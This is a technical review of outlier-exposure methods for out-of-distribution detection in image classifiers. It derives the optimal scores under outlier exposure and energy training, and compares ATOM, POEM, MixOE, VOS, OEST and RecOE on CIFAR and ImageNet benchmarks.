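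Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 remains without the boosting. When Hofmann and colleagues drew the outliers uniformly at random, FPR95 rose only to 1.46%. When they also removed the small network that computes separate features for detection, it rose to 2.06%, still lower than with energy training. Without the $E_b$ term, it was 50.40%. The comparison with stored examples therefore seems to matter more than the choice of difficult outliers, at least on these test datasets. On other datasets, designed to expose weaknesses in detectors, Hopfield Boosting classified a substantial number of outliers as in-distribution, as did energy training.

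## What the trained scores estimate

Outlier exposure and energy training use different losses, but both train a network to compare how common an input is in the ID data with how common it is among the auxiliary outliers. The derivations below show this by finding the output that minimises each loss at a single input, assuming a network with unlimited capacity and data. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Bitterwolf and colleagues, proves the result for both losses in terms of the probability that an input is ID. The derivations here use densities instead, and neither this form nor the worked numbers come from that paper. All FPR95 figures treat ID inputs as positive.

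### The best output under outlier exposure

Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ be the density of ID data at an input $x$, and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ the density of auxiliary outliers there. When $x$ appears as an ID example, its target is its class label. When it appears as an outlier, its target is the uniform distribution. If the network gives class $y$ the probability $q_y$, the expected contribution of $x$ to the loss is

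$$-\sum_{y=1}^{K}\left(p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(y \mid x) + \frac{\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{K}\right)\log q_y$$

The brackets act as a single blended target. Cross-entropy is lowest when the output equals the target, so dividing the brackets by their sum gives the best output:

$$q_y = r\,p(y \mid x) + \frac{1-r}{K}, \qquad r = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

With ten classes, $\lambda = 0.5$ and an input whose class is certain, $r$ is 2/3 and the confidence is 0.70 when the two densities are equal. If outliers are ten times denser, $r$ falls to 1/6 and the confidence to 0.25. The same class still ranks first, so in principle outlier exposure need not reduce accuracy.

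Confidence also falls when the class is unclear, which can mislead a detector. Suppose an animal could equally well be a cat or a dog, and outliers around it are a tenth as dense as ID data. Its confidence is 0.48. An input that is clearly a truck, in a region where outliers are 2.5 times denser than ID data, gets 0.50, so a detector using confidence would rank the truck as more likely to be ID. The cross-entropy $H(U;p)$, which is higher for ID data, ranks them correctly, with 4.42 for the animal and 2.67 for the truck. It does so because it depends strongly on the smallest probabilities, which are lower for the animal. This may be why the cross-entropy detected more outliers than softmax confidence after outlier exposure.

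Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a case in which no score based on the class probabilities can work. A classifier sorts photographs of one-euro coins by issuing country, and half of the photographs show the side that is the same in every country. The auxiliary outliers are poker chips. Every class is equally likely for a photograph of the common side, so the best output is uniform whatever the value of $r$. The best output for a poker chip is also uniform, even though a simple classifier could easily tell coins from chips.

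### The best energy

For energy training, the expected contribution of $x$ to the energy terms is

$$\lambda\Big(p_{\text{in}}(x)\max(0,\,E-m_{\text{in}})^2 + p_{\text{out}}(x)\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E)^2\Big)$$

Below $m_{\text{in}}$ only the outlier penalty acts, and it pushes the energy up. Above $m_{\text{out}}$ only the ID penalty acts, and it pushes the energy down. The best value therefore lies between the margins, where the two pushes balance:

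$$p_{\text{in}}(x)\,(E-m_{\text{in}}) = p_{\text{out}}(x)\,(m_{\text{out}}-E)$$

Solving for $E$ gives

$$E = m_{\text{out}} - (m_{\text{out}}-m_{\text{in}})\,s, \qquad s = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

The best energy is an average of the two margins, weighted by the two densities. With margins of -23 and -5, the best energy is -21.2 at $s = 0.9$ and -14 at $s = 0.5$. The weight $\lambda$ does not affect this average because it multiplies both penalties.

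The energy terms do not conflict with cross-entropy here, because adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not the softmax. The network can satisfy both by setting each logit to $\log p(y \mid x) - E$. If three classes have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the best energy is -14, the logits are 13.64, 12.39 and 11.70. The coin classifier could give low energy to the common side of a coin and high energy to a poker chip, with a uniform softmax for both.

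A real network has limited capacity and uses the same weights for both tasks, so energy training can still reduce accuracy. In one experiment by Bitterwolf and colleagues, it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.16% to 73.47%.

### The link to an ID-versus-outlier classifier

A simpler detector would ignore the classes and learn only to tell ID examples from auxiliary outliers. If it is trained with equal weight on each group, its optimal output is $s$. The optimal energy always falls as $s$ rises, so both scores rank all inputs in the same order and have the same AUROC and FPR95. If the test outliers come from the same distribution as the auxiliary ones, no score can do better on either metric.

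After energy training, energy estimates the density ratio between the ID data and the particular set of outliers used in training. Liu and colleagues present it as a measure of input density, but an input that is rare in the ID data can still have low energy if it is even rarer among those outliers.

Ranking inputs by their ID density is equivalent to ranking them with a classifier trained to separate ID data from uniform noise, because the noise has the same density everywhere. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest that this equivalence is why density models make poor detectors. Learning to tell CIFAR-10 photographs from noise requires little knowledge of how they differ from other photographs.

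### Inputs that neither dataset contains

Both losses weight each input by its densities under the ID data and the auxiliary outliers. Where both densities are close to zero, the network's output has almost no effect on the loss, and a finite training set may contain no examples nearby. An image of a house number could be such an input for a CIFAR-10 classifier whose auxiliary outliers are ordinary web photographs. The network's output there depends on its architecture and on how far the features it learned from other inputs carry over. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the aim of outlier exposure as learning to detect whether an input comes from the ID data or the auxiliary outliers. Their claim that this generalises to other outliers rests on their experiments, since the loss does not guarantee it.

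Models that should in theory rank inputs identically can disagree widely on inputs unlike their training data. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish CIFAR-10 from uniform noise and compared it with two generative models, PixelCNN++ and a variational autoencoder. In theory all three should give the same ranking, and all three separated CIFAR-10 from noise with an AUROC of 100%. On SVHN, the AUROC was 71% for the classifier, 7% for PixelCNN++ and 21% for the autoencoder. On LSUN classroom scenes, the figures were 35%, 89% and 83%, in the same order.

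Varying the weight $\lambda$ in outlier exposure gives similar evidence. Among inputs whose class is equally certain, changing $\lambda$ does not change the ideal ranking. But when the same researchers raised $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 2 on CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 fell from 52.35% to 33.25%. FPR95 fell from 56.15% to 1.70% on smoothed noise but hardly changed on CIFAR-10 photographs (82.44% to 83.28%). The gain came mostly on inputs far from the ID data, where the ideal output is a poor guide to a trained network's output.

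Any difference between the ID and outlier training images can help lower the loss, so a network can also estimate the ratio from a detail unrelated to image content. Bitterwolf and colleagues observed that when the ID images and the outliers had been resized with different interpolation methods, an ID-versus-outlier classifier reached 100% training accuracy but did not generalise to the test outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues saw a similar failure when they used noise-distorted images as outliers. The classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before.

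### How the simple classifier compares in practice

To test the theory, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained Wide Residual Networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with auxiliary outliers from OpenImages, a collection of about nine million photographs. They built the ID-versus-outlier classifier both as a separate network and as a shared version, which adds one output to an ordinary classifier so that both tasks use the same features. They also multiplied the shared version's estimate of $s$ by the largest class probability. Like softmax confidence after outlier exposure, the resulting score combines class information with ID-versus-outlier information.

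The table gives average FPR95 and then average AUROC, both in percent. The test outliers include photographs, house numbers and two kinds of noise. The last two columns use 80 Million Tiny Images as the auxiliary outliers.

| Method | CIFAR-10, OpenImages | CIFAR-100, OpenImages | CIFAR-10, Tiny Images | CIFAR-100, Tiny Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outlier training | 53.01 / 91.85 | 67.57 / 82.13 | 64.62 / 85.75 | 82.26 / 77.48 |
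| Outlier exposure | 15.20 / 97.28 | 35.03 / 90.37 | 8.27 / 97.64 | 34.89 / 91.72 |
| Energy training | 18.59 / 93.20 | 35.91 / 88.67 | 9.01 / 97.32 | 32.95 / 91.67 |
| ID-versus-outlier, separate | 23.49 / 89.03 | 32.50 / 84.30 | – | – |
| ID-versus-outlier, shared | 19.56 / 92.51 | 31.86 / 84.62 | 7.56 / 97.90 | 32.74 / 91.84 |
| Shared, times class probability | 16.00 / 97.26 | 33.01 / 90.74 | 7.47 / 97.96 | 32.71 / 92.03 |

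The simple classifier performs almost as well as the specialised losses, and adding the class probability removes most of the remaining gap. The comparison with energy training is not quite equal, because with OpenImages the researchers fine-tuned that network for 10 epochs and trained the others for 100. For Tiny Images, they used the networks published with the original papers. Over five runs with OpenImages on CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 was 15.49% (standard deviation 0.32 points) for outlier exposure and 16.28% (standard deviation 0.39 points) for the combined score.

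A reject class also did well in these experiments, unlike in those of Hendrycks and colleagues. With OpenImages and CIFAR-10, its average FPR95 was 18.83% when the score was the reject class's probability, and 16.52% when the score was the largest probability among the ordinary classes. In theory, the first score is $s$ alone and the second is $s$ times the class probability.

The averages combine very different results for different kinds of outlier. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and OpenImages as the auxiliary outliers, the shared classifier had an FPR95 of 4.65% on house numbers, compared with 9.58% for outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100 photographs, its FPR95 was 77.50%, worse than the 60.43% of a network with no outlier training, while outlier exposure had 54.05%. Energy training, which in theory estimates the same ratio as the shared classifier, was also worse than no outlier training on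 these photographs, at 65.60%.

This is probably because OpenImages is too easy to tell from CIFAR-10. On held-out OpenImages photographs, the shared classifier's FPR95 was 0.04%, compared with 3.46% for outlier exposure. It is the better detector when the test outliers match the training outliers, as the theory predicts. But the cue that separates OpenImages from CIFAR-10 does not help with CIFAR-100, which came from the same source as CIFAR-10, Tiny Images. When Tiny Images supplied the training outliers, the shared classifier's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 photographs fell to 24.70%, slightly better than outlier exposure at 26.12%.

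Training with SVHN as the auxiliary outliers gave a more extreme result. For CIFAR-10, the shared classifier detected SVHN perfectly, but its average AUROC on other outliers was only 58.47%. Multiplying its score by the class probability raised this average to 90.18%, compared with 88.37% for outlier exposure. Class information matters most when the auxiliary outliers are unrepresentative of the test outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the combined score as the safest choice when the test outliers are unknown.

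Sharing features also improved out-of-distribution detection from the ordinary class outputs on CIFAR-10. Their softmax confidence had an average FPR95 of 29.34%, compared with 53.01% for a network with no outlier training, even though the loss did not penalise high confidence on outliers. On CIFAR-100, the same comparison showed almost no gain (67.23% against 67.57%).

One clear practical advantage of the ID-versus-outlier classifier is that its ID examples need no class labels. When only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images had labels, outlier exposure could use only that tenth and had an average FPR95 of 86.41%. The shared classifier learned from all the images and had an average FPR95 of 28.43%. It was also more accurate on the ten classes, at 86.65% against 72.53%.

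### Using the features as well as the logits

All the trained scores discussed so far, apart from Hopfield Boosting, are computed from a network's outputs. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that this discards useful information in the features from which the last layer computes the logits. Their CIFAR-10 network has 128 features and ten logits, and its last layer is linear, so the features can vary in at least 118 independent directions without changing any logit.

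With unlimited capacity, this loss would not matter, because the density ratio is a single number and the energy can represent it. The argument must therefore be about how well a score generalises or what a network can learn with limited training.

Their method, RecOE, describes each group by a subspace, a small set of directions in which its features vary most. It uses 64 directions per group for CIFAR-10 and 512 for ImageNet. To score an input, it takes these steps:

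1. Scale the input's features to unit length and subtract the average features of each group, which gives one version per group.
2. Project each version onto that group's subspace.
3. Measure the squared length of what the projection leaves out, called the reconstruction error.
4. Subtract the ID error from the outlier error.

A high score means that the ID subspace describes the input better than the outlier subspace does. Ignoring the averages, suppose an input's features have a component of 0.8 along the only ID direction and 0.6 along the only outlier direction. The ID error is then 0.36, the outlier error is 0.64, and the score is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28.

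Training adjusts the network and both subspaces together. Besides the usual cross-entropy, the loss penalises each group's error in its own subspace, errors below a margin in the other group's subspace, and overlap between the two subspaces. Neither the scaled features nor their average can be longer than 1, so the error cannot exceed 4. Shen and colleagues set the margin to 5 on ImageNet, so the margin penalty there is never zero.

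RecOE still compares ID data with one set of outliers. If each group's features were spread evenly within their subspace, with equal Gaussian noise around each subspace, the score would equal the logarithm of the density ratio up to scale and a constant. This connection, which the paper does not draw, suggests that RecOE gives a network a different way to estimate the same ratio.

The table compares average results, in percent. The auxiliary outliers were Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR-10 and images from a larger version of ImageNet for ImageNet-1K, the usual thousand-class version.

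| Method | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | ImageNet-1K, FPR95 | ImageNet-1K, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 13.76 | 97.53 | 61.94 | 81.58 |
| Energy training | 18.15 | 90.90 | 66.94 | 79.93 |
| Mahalanobis++ (post-hoc) | 19.56 | 95.90 | 49.54 | 88.14 |
| RecOE | 4.36 | 98.68 | 36.32 | 91.06 |

Accuracy was about the same as with outlier exposure, and each epoch of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 took 18.4% longer. Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 came from Places365, where FPR95 fell from 44.86% to 8.27%. On ImageNet, RecOE did best on iNaturalist, at 7.85%, but on Textures it did much worse than Mahalanobis++, at 55.08% against 5.71%. Energy training did worse than outlier exposure on both datasets, whereas most results in the previous section showed the reverse. Which loss does better evidently depends on the auxiliary outliers.

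The best evidence for the argument about features comes from a version that leaves the ImageNet network unchanged and learns only the two subspaces. Its FPR95 was 46.78%, compared with 61.94% for outlier exposure, which fine-tuned the whole network. So the original features must already contain information that outlier exposure does not bring into the logits.

The case for a second subspace is weaker, although Shen and colleagues call the two-subspace design indispensable. On ImageNet, a version trained and tested with only the ID subspace had an FPR95 of 38.18%. This was less than two points above the full method's, which varied by about two points between runs.

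They also tested a harder setting, with 100 ImageNet classes as the ID data and 800 others as the auxiliary outliers. RecOE lowered FPR95 from 69.17% with outlier exposure to 63.57%, but AUROC fell from 85.78% to 80.78%. RecOE therefore accepted fewer outliers at the FPR95 threshold but ranked ID data against outliers less accurately overall. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee for outliers unlike those in training.

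## Choosing, weighting and synthesising outliers

Detectors with trained scores learn to separate ID data from the particular outliers used in training, so the choice of outliers affects what they learn. A developer can choose a better outlier collection, pick the most useful images from a collection, mix outliers with ID images, or make artificial outliers instead of collecting them. ID inputs are the positive class in FPR95 figures unless stated otherwise.

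### What makes an outlier set useful

Hendrycks and colleagues varied the auxiliary outliers to find out which properties matter. They often used only about 800,000 images (1% of the 80 Million Tiny Images), and reducing this to 50,000 made almost no difference to detection.

The variety of outliers mattered more. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers had an average AUPR of 78.5%, with OOD as the positive class. The AUPR rose to 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50, and further classes barely helped. It was 59.2% without outlier training and 90.5% with Tiny Images as outliers.

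This test does not fully separate the effect of variety from that of size, because each CIFAR-100 class adds 500 training images. But a CIFAR-100 classifier trained with CIFAR-10 as the outliers hardly improved, even though CIFAR-10 has 50,000 images. Ten classes seem to be too few, however many images they contain. The 78.5% may also be too favourable, since CIFAR-100 is one of the usual test sets for CIFAR-10.

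The outliers must also differ from the ID data in content, not in trivial details. Noisy copies of ID images fail for this reason, as the previous section described. Text outliers can have a similar problem, so before training a character-level language model, Hendrycks and colleagues converted the Wikipedia outliers to lower case and removed characters that never occur in the newspaper text used as ID data. They found that making outlier text resemble the ID text in this way improved detection significantly, and suggest that a network otherwise learns easy cues that reveal the source.

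The outliers' subject matter can be quite different from that of the ID data. For the film review classifier, replacing Wikipedia with books from Project Gutenberg changed the AUROC only from 89.3% to 90.1%. In a preliminary experiment with handwritten digits as the ID data, training on web photographs raised the AUPR from 94.2% to 97.0%.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried giving difficult outliers more weight in the loss. Detection improved on the hardest test outliers but became slightly worse on inputs such as noise. A detector needs to recognise both kinds, so training on the hardest examples is not always best.

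### How few outliers are enough

*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) reduced the number of outliers much further. It studied anomaly detection, in which the familiar data have no class labels. In the main test, one class counts as normal and all the others as anomalous. An ordinary two-class network, trained to separate the normal images from only 256 random photographs, beat the best earlier methods on ImageNet. With a single well-chosen outlier, the AUROC was still 79.3%.

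These results do not carry over directly to a classifier with many classes. When Liznerski and colleagues combined many classes into one normal set and left out a single class as the anomaly, they needed more outliers to get the best performance. This setup is closer to the task of a CIFAR-10 detector, whose ID data span ten classes. Random photographs were also not very informative when the normal data were textures or manufactured parts, where an anomaly might be a defective screw.

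With fewer than 32 outliers, or with uninformative ones, a different loss worked better than the ordinary two-class one. An ordinary classifier draws a flat boundary through its feature space, and everything on one side counts as normal. Liznerski and colleagues instead trained a network whose features $\phi(x)$ give the probability of being normal as

$$e^{-\lVert \phi(x) \rVert^2}$$

Normal images gather near the origin, and outliers move away from it. An image at distance 0.5 has a 0.78 probability of being normal, and one at distance 2 has a probability of 0.02, whatever its direction. The normal region is therefore a ball, and the detector can flag a new outlier even if its features point in a different direction from those of every training outlier. A flat boundary would classify a new outlier on the normal side as normal, however far away it was.

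### Keeping the outliers that are hard to recognise

Most photographs in a large collection are easy to tell from the ID data, and a network learns little from seeing more of them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, therefore choose new outliers before every pass through the ID data. Their classifier has an extra class for outliers, and its probability serves as the detection score. The selection works as follows for CIFAR:

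1. Draw 400,000 images at random from the auxiliary outliers.
2. Compute each image's outlier probability with the current network.
3. Sort the images from the lowest probability to the highest, which puts the hardest first.
4. Skip a fraction $q$ of the 400,000 and keep the next 100,000.
5. Train for one epoch on the ID data and the kept outliers, then return to step 1.

With $q = 0.125$, for example, the method discards the 50,000 hardest images and keeps those ranked from 50,001 to 150,000. It skips the hardest images because some of them may not be outliers. Tiny Images contains many near-duplicates of CIFAR photographs, and a picture of a truck that the network confidently classifies as a truck should not be used as an outlier.

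Chen and colleagues chose $q$ using held-out Tiny Images and settled on 0.125 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100. The table shows the average FPR95 on unaltered test outliers. ATOM also trains on outliers altered by an adversary, as does the random-selection variant in the first row.

| Outliers kept | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.65 | 51.50 | – |
| $q = 0$ (hardest) | 2.24 | 44.38 | 0.07 |
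| $q = 0.125$ | 1.69 | 26.91 | 1.30 |
| $q = 0.25$ | 2.34 | 32.43 | 1.36 |
| $q = 0.5$ | 4.03 | 32.30 | 2.11 |
| $q = 0.75$ (easiest) | 5.35 | 38.56 | 2.91 |

Selection reduced FPR95 from 2.65% to 1.69% on CIFAR-10 and from 51.50% to 32.30% on CIFAR-100. With SVHN as the ID data, the hardest outliers worked best, as we would expect if web photographs contain few house numbers. On CIFAR-10, a poor choice of $q$ gave worse results than choosing outliers at random.

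The CIFAR-100 column is harder to explain. Every setting beat random choice, including the one that keeps only the easiest quarter. If difficulty alone mattered, random choice should perform somewhere between the hardest and the easiest images. Some of the gain must come from something else, perhaps variation between training runs. Chen and colleagues used the validation images to choose $q = 0.5$, although 0.125 would have given a lower FPR95 on the test outliers.

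Changing the outlier collection helped about as much as selecting from it. Replacing Tiny Images with a low-resolution version of ImageNet reduced FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 32.30% to 15.49%. The ImageNet collection has far fewer near-duplicates of CIFAR images, and with it the hardest outliers gave the best results on all three ID datasets.

Chen and colleagues support their method with a simplified model. The ID data form a round Gaussian cloud, and the detector is a sphere that should enclose it. Outliers just outside the cloud help to locate the sphere's centre, because a badly placed sphere would include some of them. Distant outliers don't help, because they fall outside both well-placed and badly placed spheres. ID examples hidden among the outliers do harm, because a well-placed sphere is penalised for enclosing them. Under these assumptions, Chen and colleagues prove that keeping only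 the outliers at moderate distances reduces the number of ID examples needed.

The density ratio from the previous section shows what selection changes. Suppose the method keeps an outlier at $x$ with probability $a(x)$ and keeps a fraction $\bar a$ of all outliers. The outlier density in the loss is then $a(x)\,p_{\text{out}}(x)/\bar a$ instead of $p_{\text{out}}(x)$, and the ideal ID share becomes

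$$s = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + a(x)\,p_{\text{out}}(x)/\bar a}$$

At a point where the two densities are equal, $s = 0.5$ without selection. If the method keeps one outlier in eight overall but every outlier at this point, $s$ falls to 1/9. With energy margins of -23 and -5, the ideal energy there rises from -14 to -7. The detector then flags more outliers near the ID data, but also more of the ID inputs there. Where the method keeps no outliers, the loss no longer pushes the score either way. This may be why Hendrycks and colleagues saw slightly worse detection of noise when they concentrated on hard examples.

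### Choosing outliers under an uncertain boundary

ATOM selects outliers using the network's current estimate of the boundary. If that estimate is wrong, it may keep choosing from the wrong region. *POEM* (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022) allows for this by drawing a different plausible boundary in each epoch. This technique, called posterior sampling or Thompson sampling, comes from problems in which a learner must use what it knows while still trying alternatives.

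POEM places a second linear layer on top of the network's features, beside the one that classifies. This layer has a weight vector $w$ and gives an image the score $w \cdot \phi(x)$, which should be positive for outliers and negative for ID data. A score of zero marks the boundary. POEM keeps a probability distribution over the possible values of $w$ and proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a weight vector $w$ from the distribution.
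2. Draw 400,000 auxiliary outliers and compute $-|w \cdot \phi(x)|$ for each, which is highest at the boundary.
3. Keep the 50,000 outliers with the highest values.
4. Train the network for one epoch on ID data and these outliers, with the cross-entropy and energy losses.
5. Update the distribution over $w$ with features stored from the last four epochs, and return to step 1.

The update in step 5 is Bayesian linear regression. It looks for weights that give outliers a score of 3 and ID images a score of -3, which correspond to outlier probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. Let the columns of $\Phi$ be the stored features, $y$ the target scores, $\sigma^2$ the assumed noise in those targets, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of $w$ before any data. The new distribution is Gaussian:

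$$w \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\sigma^{-2} P^{-1}\Phi y,\; P^{-1}\big), \qquad P = \sigma^{-2}\Phi\Phi^{\top} + \Sigma^{-1}$$

$P$ is larger in directions where the stored features vary more, and the weights vary less there from draw to draw. The draws differ widely in directions with little data. For example, an outlier with features (2, 1) scores 1 under the weights (1, -1), but only 0.2 under (0.8, -1.4). If both sets of weights are plausible, POEM will sometimes treat this outlier as close to the boundary and train on it. A method that used only the first set might never choose it.

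Ming and colleagues compared POEM with random selection and ATOM's selection rule, the latter used without adversarial training. All the networks had the same architecture, and the auxiliary outliers came from low-resolution ImageNet. The table gives average FPR95 and training time.

| Choice of outliers | Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Energy | 4.62 | 19.25 | 5.0 |
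| Random, three times as many | Energy | – | 19.19 | 8.9 |
| ATOM's rule | Extra outlier class | 4.38 | 19.96 | 7.4 |
| POEM | Energy | 2.54 | 15.14 | 10.3 |

POEM reduced FPR95 on CIFAR-100 by about four points compared with choosing outliers at random, but took twice as long to train. Its FPR95 had a standard deviation of 1.16 points over five runs. Tripling the number of random outliers made almost no difference, which agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues' finding that the number of outliers matters little. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 73.41% with POEM and 72.39% with random choice.

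The abstract compares POEM with ATOM's rule and reports a relative reduction of 42.0% on CIFAR-10 and 24.2% on CIFAR-100. That comparison changes the loss as well as the selection, so it cannot show how much posterior sampling adds. The first and last rows of the table are a better guide, because both use the energy loss. (The paper gives the energy margins as -7 for ID data and -25 for outliers, presumably the wrong way round.)

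ATOM's rule shows no advantage over random choice on CIFAR-100 here, but in Chen and colleagues' experiments it cut FPR95 by 19 points. Their outliers came from Tiny Images, which contains many pictures that resemble the ID classes. Selection seems to help less when the collection has few such pictures.

### Mixing ID images with outliers

Selection can only find useful outliers if the collection contains them. For a classifier that distinguishes 200 bird species, the difficult outlier is a bird of another species, which a general photograph collection may lack. In *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) call such outliers fine-grained. They tested detectors on datasets of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds, holding out some classes from each as test outliers. For auxiliary outliers they used web photographs, after removing 491,000 images related to the four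 subjects.

Their method, MixOE, creates intermediate images by blending an ID image with an outlier:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_{\text{in}} + (1-\lambda)x_{\text{out}}, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_{\text{in}} + (1-\lambda)U$$

Here $y_{\text{in}}$ gives all the probability to the ID image's class, and $U$ is the uniform distribution, so the target becomes less confident as the outlier's share grows. If $\lambda = 0.6$ and there are 200 classes, the target probability for the ID image's class is 0.602. The method draws a new $\lambda$ for every training batch. A second version pastes a rectangle from one image into the other instead of blending all the pixels, with $\lambda$ as the ID image's share of the area.

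The table shows the percentage of test outliers that each network detected when it accepted 95% of ID images, averaged over three ways of holding out classes. The first figure in each cell is for images from the other three datasets, and the second is for held-out classes of the same dataset.

| ID data | No outlier training | Outlier exposure | MixOE, pasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 71.2 / 21.4 | 98.8 / 20.1 | 99.3 / 29.5 |
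| Cars | 87.4 / 56.1 | 99.9 / 52.5 | 99.9 / 68.9 |
| Butterflies | 88.5 / 32.8 | 93.4 / 31.0 | 93.9 / 40.2 |
| Birds | 68.7 / 22.4 | 98.0 / 21.4 | 91.9 / 26.7 |

Outlier exposure made other kinds of object much easier to detect but slightly harmed the detection of held-out classes on all four datasets. Energy training did no better, lowering the detection of held-out cars by 9.9 points on average. MixOE improved both kinds of detection on all four datasets, but it still missed nearly three quarters of the held-out birds. With the bird classifier, it also detected fewer of the other kinds of object than outlier exposure did.

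When Zhang and colleagues plotted the network's features, many held-out classes lay near or inside the ID clusters, while the web photographs lay further out. Blended images fill some of the space between the clusters and the photographs. Part of the benefit comes from blending itself, since mixing pairs of ID images without outliers also helped with held-out classes, but less. Blending may also act as extra training data for the classifier. The pasting version of MixOE raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 points, while outlier exposure lowered it by 0.3.

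*Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa, 2025) mixes the logits instead of the images. The network processes the ID image and the outlier separately, and the method averages their logits with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. Training moves the softmax of this average towards the same soft target as in MixOE. A second term, the consistency loss, penalises the distance between the averaged logits and the network's logits for the blended image.

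| Method | Consistency loss | Birds, FPR95 | Aircraft, FPR95 | Butterflies, FPR95 | Birds, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixOE | No | 3.50 | 1.22 | 1.43 | 84.88 |
| MixOE | Yes | 0.37 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 79.63 |
| Logit mixing | No | 12.75 | 5.90 | 3.52 | 82.75 |
| Logit mixing | Yes | 0.83 | 0.00 | 1.04 | 81.50 |

Mixing the logits was worse than mixing the images until Shinohara and colleagues added the consistency loss. This is probably because averaged logits depend only on the two original images. The network never processes an image from the space between ID data and outliers, so nothing controls its output there. The consistency loss supplies such an image. It also improved ordinary MixOE on birds and aircraft, so it may well be the more useful of the two ideas, although it lowered MixOE's accuracy on birds by about five points.

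These rates are far below those in MixOE's own tests on held-out classes, where around 73% of the unfamiliar birds passed. Both papers describe the same datasets and the same way of holding out classes, but they cannot have measured the same thing. The results are useful for comparing methods within each paper, but not between the two.

### Sampling outliers from the edge of the features

Lee and colleagues, as described earlier, trained a generative network to produce outlier images. Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), developed by Du and colleagues, creates outliers as points in the feature space of the classifier's last hidden layer rather than as images.

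VOS computes the average features of each class and a shared covariance matrix, which together define a Gaussian for each class. It then draws many points from each Gaussian and keeps only those with the lowest density as virtual outliers. These go through the last layer to give logits and an energy, and the logistic energy loss trains the network to separate them from real ID features. Because the virtual outliers start as features, the outlier part of the loss directly trains only what comes after the hidden layer.

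In many dimensions, the least likely draws from a Gaussian are only slightly further from its mean than typical draws. Suppose there are 512 features and VOS keeps the least likely of 10,000 draws. If we rescale each feature to have a standard deviation of one, a typical draw lies about 22.6 from the class mean and the least likely one about 25.3, which is only 12% further. This virtual outlier is a good example of a near outlier if the Gaussian fits well, but an error in the fitted covariance could easily be larger than the gap.

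Zhang and colleagues raise a related objection to VOS, that class features may not be Gaussian, especially when there are many classes. They also mention difficulties in scaling it to CIFAR-100. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* later reports a small benefit on CIFAR-100, with an average FPR95 of 54.32% for VOS, compared with 56.26% for the energy score of a network without outlier training. On CIFAR-10, the figures are 45.97% and 48.24%.

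### Transforming ID images into outliers

The same paper proposes a simpler source of outliers, OEST (Outlier Exposure by Simple Transformations). For CIFAR-10 it uses six ways of altering an ID image:

- erasing part of it
- shuffling its patches
- rotating it
- adding random noise
- blurring it
- keeping only its edges

For CIFAR-100 it adds RandAugment, a standard tool that applies a mixture of changes to each image. The altered images serve as outliers while an existing classifier trains for ten more epochs. Hendrycks and colleagues had found noisy copies useless as outliers, but noise is only one of several changes here, so the network cannot succeed by learning a single pattern.

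The basic version of OEST uses the energy loss with two margins. An improved version, OEST*, replaces it with what the paper calls an energy-barrier loss. For an ID image $x$ and an altered image $x^+$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{E(x^+) - E(x)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the scale of the energy difference. With $\beta = 1$, the loss is 0.69 when the two energies are equal, 0.007 when the altered image's energy is higher by 5, and 5.007 when it is lower by 5. (The paper omits the minus sign, without which training would reduce the difference.)

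The argument for this loss is that $\log Z$ cancels in a difference between two energies, where $Z$ is the constant that turns energies into densities. This matters because $Z$ changes as the network trains, so lowering an image's energy does not necessarily raise its density under the model. But the loss does not fix the overall level of the energies, and neither did the single relative margin that Liu and colleagues found less stable than two separate ones. In these experiments, the new loss did better than two margins on CIFAR-100, with an average FPR95 of 39.25% against 49.78%, and almost the same on CIFAR-10, at 15.33% against 15.61%.

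The paper also gives a theorem about why altered images should help with real outliers. It considers a linear last layer whose class weight vectors have a length of at most $B$. Moving a feature vector by a distance $d$ then changes the energy by at most $Bd$, because the gradient of the energy is, apart from its sign, an average of the class vectors. For a real outlier with features $x'$, the theorem assumes that some altered image satisfies

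$$E(x^+) - E(x) > B\,\lVert x' - x^+ \rVert + \gamma$$

with $\gamma \ge 0$. The energy of the outlier is at least $E(x^+) - B\lVert x' - x^+\rVert$, so it exceeds the ID image's energy by more than $\gamma$.

The proof is sound, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the altered image lies close to the outlier in feature space, or has an energy so high that the distance does not matter. This may hold for an outlier that resembles the ID data, but there is no obvious reason why a shuffled airplane should lie near a house number. The paper acknowledges that the assumption may fail for a trained classifier and presents the theorem as motivation for the loss.

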